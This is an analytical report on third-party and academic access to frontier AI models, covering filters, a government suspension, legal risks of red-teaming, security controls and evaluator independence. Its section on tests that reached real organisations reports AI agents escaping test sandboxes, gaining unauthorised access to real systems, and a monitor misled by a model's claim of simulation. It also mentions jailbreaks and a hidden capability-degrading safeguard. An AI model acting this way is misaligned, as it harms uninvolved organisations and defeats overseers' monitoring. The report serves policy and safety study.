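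Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the last of these targets as narrow, with examples such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic expected no effect on the vast majority of AI research. It worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, and its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

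Most of the classifiers visibly passed requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the one for frontier AI development worked differently at first. According to the original wording, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users would not see this safeguard, and Fable 5 would not hand over to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by altering the prompt, steering its activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a long technical document, but an affected user would have received a worse answer with no sign of the cause.

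AI researchers objected strongly. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reported that the fiercest reaction came from Western researchers, though Anthropic had aimed the restrictions at Chinese laboratories. Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the restrictions within 48 hours, as Dent (2026) also reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Since 11 June the classifier has worked like the others. Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to an Opus model and tell the user. Through the programming interface, a flagged request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has chosen to fall back to another model. Anthropic still restricts the same subjects.

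The researchers had good reason to object to the secrecy in particular, because someone measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research could have recorded a weakness that Anthropic had put there, with no way to tell. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. A university group that studies how models are trained could easily have been one of those organisations.

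Visible filters also interfere with research. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported triggering one with standard cancer terminology. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. This is an annoyance for researchers who use the model, but a bigger problem for those who measure it. At a 5% fallback rate, 150 of 3,000 answers would come from a different model, and they would not be a random sample because most would concern the restricted subjects. Testers can use the notices to identify these answers and report them separately, but they still won't know how Fable 5 would have answered.

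Anthropic lifts some safeguards for people it has vetted. Mythos 5 went first to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers", and Anthropic planned a similar programme for biologists who intend to put it to beneficial use. These programmes select people who need the model for their own work. A computer scientist who wants to find out what the unfiltered model gets wrong may be just as trustworthy, but doesn't obviously belong to either group.

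### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Customers lost both models three days after the launch. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

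According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government acted on security grounds after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company, which had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order and found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

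The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

The interruption probably did little damage to research, because few academic projects are likely to have depended on a three-day-old model, and most could have waited 19 days. But a researcher planning a two-year study now has to allow for interruptions that developers' retirement policies do not cover. Anthropic usually gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but this time it gave none because the order did not allow for any.

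Orders based on nationality are especially awkward for universities, which recruit students and staff worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on AI users' nationality. A laboratory under a similar order might have to exclude some doctoral students from a project, and researchers abroad could lose access altogether. In July, a committee of British MPs warned that foreign powers could cut UK scientists off from key technologies, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

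The newspaper Dawn reported that soon after the June order, OpenAI agreed to let the US government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. It also described growing interest in open-weight models because nobody can take them back. As evidence, it cited OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that period came before the order, so price is likely to explain much of the fall. The June events still strengthen the case for researchers to use an open-weight model whenever their research question allows it.

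### The tests the UK institute missed

Even the UK's AISI, a government body with long-standing access arrangements, did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the model launched on 1 September 2026. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of such tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it was released.

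Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a report by Politico that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The official's account is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release a few weeks earlier, unless US authorities had finished testing it first.

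Academics rarely take part in pre-release tests, so they lost little directly. But the case for leaving urgent safety checks to state institutes holds only if the institutes can get the models. Outside the United States, their access now seems to depend on US policy as well as on the developer. A British university seeking the same access would have no such arrangements to appeal to.

### What the terms forbid

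Finding flaws often means asking a model for things that its developer prohibits. To test whether a model will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it for hate speech. That breaks most developers' usage policies, and therefore the contract that every customer accepts. The developer can then close the account or sue.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during work in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In one public case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people opening new accounts.

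A researcher who loses an account loses it for every other project too. Longpre and colleagues think that many researchers therefore avoid riskier questions, test in ways that others have used without penalty, or share their findings only with friends. They base this on informal discussions among colleagues, which they note did not include people who had been deterred altogether. The evidence shows that suspensions happen and that researchers worry about them, but not how much research they prevent.

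Open-weight models carry less risk of interrupted service because nobody can suspend a copy on the researcher's own machine. They still come with licences, however. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the user brought an intellectual property lawsuit over the model's outputs.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Two US laws might expose a tester to more than a contract claim. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. A developer could argue that it had authorised only prompts within its usage policy, so a jailbreak exceeded that authorisation. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it held that a police officer entitled to use a database did not exceed his authorised access by searching it for an improper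 reason. A paying customer who sends a forbidden prompt is in a somewhat similar position, but someone who opens a new account after a ban is more exposed.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a safety filter counts as such a measure. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024.

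Developers have strong reasons not to sue a professor, given the publicity. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked its product to produce the evidence, and asked the court to dismiss claims partly on that basis. A university's lawyers may advise against a project because of a risk like this, even if they think the university would win.

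Some testing can also be a crime, even if the developer approves of it. In some places it is illegal to knowingly generate certain kinds of images, even to show that a model will produce them. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy was written for research on security flaws, so it may not cover studies of bias or harmful advice.

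### A legal and a technical safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under set rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers offer two kinds. The legal one would commit a developer not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and to treat their research as authorised under computer-misuse law. The technical one would commit it to try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and to restore any it suspended by mistake.

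In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, avoid harming users, and delete any private data they came across. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover anything the usage policy forbids, such as jailbreaks and hateful output. Several developers already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that discretion the most important condition, because a developer could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

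One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. In lawsuits, the proposal would protect only people who followed the rules, and a court judging their conduct afterwards could distinguish them from people who sold a jailbreak. Account suspensions are harder, because a developer has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the requests are still coming in. One option is for universities or the NAIRR to approve researchers in advance, give them traceable keys, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who used Meta's social media data. The other option is to suspend the account and then allow an open appeal.

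Judging people afterwards works less well when the harm cannot be undone. If somebody gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, closing the account the next day doesn't recover the information. This objection has grown stronger since 2024, as models have become more capable. A reasonable answer would be to keep advance approval for the few most dangerous subjects and apply the broader promise to everything else, which includes most of what academics study.

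Advance approval brings back favouritism. Longpre and colleagues had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes, and Harrington and Vermeulen described developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that suits them commercially. If a developer picks which universities may approve researchers, it can leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and would let the NAIRR help choose the partners.

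A safe harbour would also leave most of the obstacles in this section in place. It would not pay for the trials or stop a government from ordering a model's withdrawal. It would protect the researcher's account, but Fable 5's classifiers would stay on and could still block answers. But it would require very little from a developer, and it would help researchers anywhere who have only a customer account.

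### Reporting a flaw, and what companies have adopted

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need somewhere to report what they find. In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group, including software security specialists, published a second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It has three parts: a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers; developer-run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and include a safe harbour; and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system is needed because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a flaw in a model also affects every product built on it.

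Such a system might have helped with the June order. Researchers at one company found a bypass in another company's model, the government heard of it, and the developer had to work out which finding had caused the order. With a standard report, all three could have examined the same prompts and outputs and checked whether other models behaved the same way. The government might still have acted as it did. If reporting a modest flaw can cause everyone to lose access to a model, including the people who reported it, some researchers will hesitate to report flaws.

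Companies have only partly adopted these ideas. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the proposal described the scope as still somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, but this finding came from the 2024 review, which had some of the same authors, and not from a new count. The 2025 publication also noted that over 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, and that companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

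Anthropic's protections for its June 2026 models included a bug bounty, which pays people for finding ways past the safeguards. A bounty rewards discoveries that the company has asked for, but it doesn't protect a researcher who wants to publish an unflattering study of something else. The bounty and the programmes that give vetted users fewer restrictions suggest that developers would rather choose their testers in advance than promise protection to anyone who follows the rules.

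## Security and confidentiality as reasons to limit access

The last premise in the case for academic access is that developers can give it at acceptable risk. People who doubt this usually cite "security", which can mean four different harms:

- Someone steals the model, or learns enough to build a copy.
- Someone misuses a version that lacks the usual safeguards.
- Trade secrets leak, such as how the developer chose its training data.
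- The test itself does damage, because the model acts on real systems.

A safeguard that works against one of these may do nothing about another.

### Theft of the model

A thief can copy a model's weights, or imitate the model by training another one on its answers.

Interfaces keep the weights on the developer's servers, but they can still reveal something about the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and others used ordinary interfaces to work out the width of some closed models (how many numbers represent each token inside them). For some smaller models, they also recovered the last layer. They did not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights, so what they obtained was not enough to run a copy. A developer may want to keep its model's width secret, but revealing it is much less serious than losing the model. Charnock and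 colleagues cite this work as evidence of a risk of grey-box access, because log-probabilities can reveal such details.

A developer can imitate a model using only its answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying of OpenAI's models to build its own. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list the case under model theft. They add that OpenAI alleged abuse of its interface, not illegal access. Anyone with enough customer accounts could try the same, so excluding universities would not prevent it. However, access to raw chains of thought would probably make imitation easier.

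The clearest case of a leak through researchers involved weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not control what happened to the model once it had shared copies.

### Misuse and trade secrets

Many safety tests need a version of the model without refusals and filters, which would also be useful to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator using it for help with a cyberattack, but it may be more likely that someone steals an honest researcher's password.

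Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Attackers could have done much more harm with a stolen key to an unrestricted model.

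Limiting a model to a few partners doesn't fully prevent unauthorized access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg's source said the group had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic was still investigating.

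A rival could also build a similar model without the weights if it learned enough about how the developer trained the original. Hurel and colleagues illustrate this with a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing details of the company's AI computing systems. He was an insider, so the case is weak evidence about outside researchers. But Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Universities pose a similar risk, since a doctoral student who has studied one developer's training methods may later work for a competitor.

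### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that tests of their models had harmed uninvolved organisations. On 21 July OpenAI reported that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations, in incidents going back to April.

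In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company, ran the test environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the connection.

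In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 caused harmful code to run on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Both companies had made mistakes in the set-up. Irregular had given a fictional target the name of a real company, a mistake that its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes to a human oversight. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the runs live or reviewed the records more thoroughly. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

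More cases emerged in August. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular had also run the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed and in a separate one with OpenAI's models. The UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that, according to AISI, the model did not escape its sandbox (the isolated test environment) and AISI found no real-world harm.

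Anthropic had stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious records. It soon restarted its own. By 31 August it had also resumed external evaluations, under conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- use a hardened sandbox, normally without internet access, and verify its configuration before every evaluation
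- have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way
- state in every prompt what the model may and may not do
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond its scope

Customers who use models with the normal safeguards don't have to do any of this.

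In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, again in an environment that Irregular had built. The first search had missed it. Staff found it only after they began assembling records for an independent investigation by METR, so the outside review was useful even before it properly began.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Further experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all four incidents, but testers can't rely on the model to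 stop if the sandbox fails.

These events are a reason for caution about certain tests, whoever runs them. Irregular is a specialist company that investors had valued at $450 million, and AISI is a government institute, so a university group has no reason to assume it would do better. But the danger came from agents that had reduced safeguards and could act on outside systems. A researcher who reads a model's activations while it completes sentences has deeper access than these testers needed, but can't cause that kind of damage.

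### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues developed their framework with 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and the security field, mostly in three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. The framework rates how much each type of access could contribute to each type of risk. A rating of "high" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to bring about without it. "Low" means that the contribution is indirect or limited. Some of the ratings are:

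| Type of access | Model theft | Reconstruction from know-how | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

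The matrix is useful because it requires developers to name the risk they are worried about. Fear of theft, for example, is a reason to restrict who can read the weights, but not to withhold evaluation results.

The ratings don't measure how likely these harms are, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. The ratings also don't show how a researcher's access compares with what customers already have. For example, prompts and outputs get a "high" rating for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can send prompts, so a professor with an ordinary account adds almost nothing to that risk.

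Changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, partly because someone could tamper with the model in ways that affect all its later users. A developer can prevent this by keeping the model on its own servers and giving each research project a separate copy. The matrix puts fine-tuning through an interface in the same row as unrestricted editing of the weights, although fine-tuning through an interface is much easier to contain.

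The framework also focuses on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and mostly leaves out a model's own misbehaviour. It came out in May 2026, two months before the first disclosures, and has no column for tests in which the model attacks a third party.

Hurel and colleagues warn only mildly against too much caution. They write that the risks do not call for a "blanket restriction", and cite earlier work arguing that overly strict policies could centralise power and stifle research. They want evaluators to request only the access they need, and developers to provide enough for a meaningful test. Participants at a RUSI event that month put more weight on the consequences of refusing access. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, they thought that access once considered sufficient no longer was for the most advanced models, partly because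 models can recognise tests, and that access therefore had to deepen in proportion to the risk.

### Vetting people and working on site

The framework lists controls for each risk and assigns them to the developer or to both sides. It doesn't cover their cost or whether a university could meet them, so any judgement on these points has to be rough.

Vetting researchers before they get access mainly reduces deliberate misuse and theft, and in principle it permits any kind of research. Universities can confirm who somebody is and what they work on, so basic checks take little effort. Full security screening takes longer and could exclude foreign students, as nationality rules would. Vetting can also become arbitrary. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that it is unclear who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal.

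Vetting didn't keep LLaMA's weights private, because a single leak from an approved group made them public. Vetting also doesn't protect against a badly configured test, since everyone involved in the summer's incidents was a trusted partner.

In on-site work, researchers use the developer's machines in its offices. This makes theft and accidental exposure less likely because no files leave the building, and it permits the deepest research, including study of training records. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). But on-site work can increase the risk to trade secrets because people remember what they see. Both sides will usually want a confidentiality agreement.

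Charnock and colleagues describe measures from other industries, such as escorts, document review rooms and a staff member who coordinates the visit. These measures take up time for people who may have no experience with them. A professor could spend a few weeks or a sabbatical at a developer. A doctoral student with a two-year project probably couldn't, unless the developer paid for it and the university was nearby.

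### Remote interfaces and secure enclaves

A remote interface runs experiments on the developer's servers and returns only the results. It protects the weights from theft better than any other option that still allows a wide range of research, from reading log-probabilities to changing activations.

A limit on how much data leaves the server can separate research from copying. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes in total, and each project may receive one gigabyte a day. Downloading the weights would take

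> 2,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 2,000 days

Even if a thief compressed the model's weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take 500 days at a limit of 1 gigabyte a day. If one token's activations at one layer are 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes, the same limit allows 50,000 such sets a day, enough to train probes on the final token of 1,000 prompts at 50 layers. The limit is less effective against people who combine several accounts, or against imitation of the model, which needs much less data. The model's structure would also be hard to hide from someone reading its activations.

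The developer has to build this service, reserve chips for it and provide support. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs such a service for open-weight models, so the idea is practical. This is the easiest safeguard for universities to meet, because a researcher needs little more than an account and the ability to write the experiment as a program.

A secure enclave uses the same kind of protected hardware that can attest which model is running. The developer puts in its weights or data, the researcher puts in a test, and only results both have approved come out. This reduces the risk of theft and leaks of trade secrets, and it keeps the developer from seeing the test questions and training on them. An enclave would suit a well-defined check, such as searching the training data for a benchmark's questions, better than open-ended exploration, where a researcher needs to see unexpected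 results before deciding what to try next.

Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They also think privacy-preserving tools like these need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. Most university groups would need the developer or a specialist to set up an enclave.

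### Logging and time limits

Logging what researchers do helps a developer detect misuse and stolen accounts while still allowing almost any research. Reading the logs takes much more work than storing them, and nobody properly examined the detailed records of the summer's incidents for months. When an agent can act on outside systems, somebody has to monitor the test as it runs.

Automated monitors can do much of this. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. But another monitor, which read chains of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

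A university can leave the logging to the developer if the experiment runs on the developer's servers. But if an agent runs in the university's own sandbox, the research group needs live monitoring and someone to respond to alerts, which few departments could provide around the clock. Logging also lets the developer see a researcher's ideas before publication. To avoid this, a third party could hold the logs and open them only when there is a specific suspicion.

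Time limits on access shorten the period in which a forgotten or stolen account can be misused. They take little effort, since credentials can expire automatically, and any university could comply. They don't prevent damage during the approved period, and they can interrupt long academic projects if access to the model ends with the credential. A developer could avoid these interruptions by renewing the researcher's credentials every three months and keeping the same model version available throughout the project.

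### What survives of the security objection

Developers have good reason not to give universities copies of closed weights. Nobody can take back a leaked file, and a remote service could support nearly all of the same research.

Developers also have good reason to restrict versions without safeguards, especially for tests in which an agent attacks computer systems. Few university groups could meet Anthropic's conditions of August 2026 on their own. Those that couldn't could still design such a test and have it run in an environment sealed and monitored by the developer or a specialist evaluator. The same conditions would be excessive for a study of grammar or political bias, where the model has no tools and its filters can stay on.

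Trade secrets are harder to protect with technology. Enclaves and remote interfaces can hide what a researcher doesn't need to see, but a researcher who attributes a behaviour to the model's training has to publish something about that training. The developer may then ask to review the paper first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review, although it removed nothing.

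Security is a weak reason to refuse researchers log-probabilities, stable model versions, or activations provided through a service with a data limit. Fine-tuning needs more care because it can undo safety training, so the altered copy should stay on the developer's servers, where its use can be filtered and logged. Under those conditions, Charnock and colleagues seem right that developers could offer grey-box access without significant security risk. OpenAI already lets ordinary customers fine-tune some of its models, so it would struggle to justify refusing universities the same access on security grounds.

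## Independence: who chooses, pays and publishes

A developer that opens its systems to an evaluator can still limit what the evaluator reports. Some of Anthropic's evaluators, for example, need its approval before they can publish. An evaluator's independence has at least five parts, and it can have some of them without the others:

- Selection: who chooses the evaluator, and who approves the people on its team?
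- Payment: who pays, and would the evaluator lose money by being critical?
- Question: who decides what the evaluator investigates?
- Evidence: who decides which models, records and staff it sees?
- Publication: who can block, delay or cut the report?

Control over evidence and publication probably matters most to the public. A paid evaluator that sees every record and decides what to publish can tell readers more than an unpaid one that sees only what the developer selected.

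### Eight arrangements side by side

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let several outside groups examine their models and records. METR took part in four of the eight arrangements in the table. The other evaluators are Apollo Research; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; Transluce, a research lab that tests AI models for safety risks; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models.

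| Case | Selection | Payment | Question | Evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | OpenAI invited the team | METR took no fee | What the agents did and why | OpenAI's records; six days on site | METR published its own report |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anthropic requires financial independence | One narrow topic | Limited access | Anthropic must approve |
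| Anthropic's third tier (six METR staff) | Anthropic | No fee | Risks, incidents and company practices | Much like an employee's, with three exclusions | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| METR's November assessment | Anthropic invited METR | No fee, but free tokens | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
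| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI | Not reported | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | No fee | Misbehaviour in one training run; quality of monitoring | Checkpoints and records from that run | Report to come |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI | Not reported | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI approves | Report to come |
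| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Not reported | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some findings public |

The developer chose the evaluator in all eight cases. According to CNA, experts see this as a threat to independence. A developer could stop inviting an evaluator that publishes something unwelcome. That hasn't happened to METR so far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but METR is one well-known group, and the public doesn't hear about critics whom a developer never invited.

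METR's funding supports its independence. It runs on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no compensation for assessing risks. It does accept access and free tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Long agent tests are expensive, so free tokens can be worth a lot, but a bigger worry is that METR couldn't do this work if the companies refused it access.

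### Six days on site at OpenAI

Lack of time can limit an investigation as much as a contract can. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the team at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them.

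They had far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. He also admitted that the team lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are doing and trying to do.

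In a case like this, the investigators' tools need checking too. If people reread 100 randomly chosen passages and found no mistakes in the agents' summaries, they could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule for clean tests, that the agents' error rate was below about 3%. That would be good enough for a general picture of the incident, but not for a claim that something never happened, because one missed message could disprove it.

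The study was incomplete, as Mother Jones notes, but without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents did. The team was also open about the study's weaknesses, so readers know which findings to treat with caution.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a system with three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow topics and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier, which only METR has reached, have similar publication rights and also get access much like an employee's.

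Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains, but it says it will generally try to share those details, after an internal review, when a question depends on them. METR keeps the team separate, so its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

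Anthropic can't veto what the six publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it has defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication.

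Anthropic lists four things a good evaluator of frontier models needs: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its first tier doesn't provide the last of these. SecureBio currently needs permission to publish, so Anthropic could have blocked any first-tier report that readers see. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

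Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator. A bank can't choose them or end the arrangement, and the regulator can act on what they find. METR can only publish, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

### What METR measured in November

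On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the results of a different project at Anthropic. The project examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

METR's staff worked on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. That comes to nearly 140 working days, more than seven times the on-site maximum for the Hugging Face team. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

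METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The estimate relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared the growth of the scores before and after October 2025:

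> acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per month before)

Scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year's gain at the new rate would have taken almost two years at the old rate.

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable methods. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

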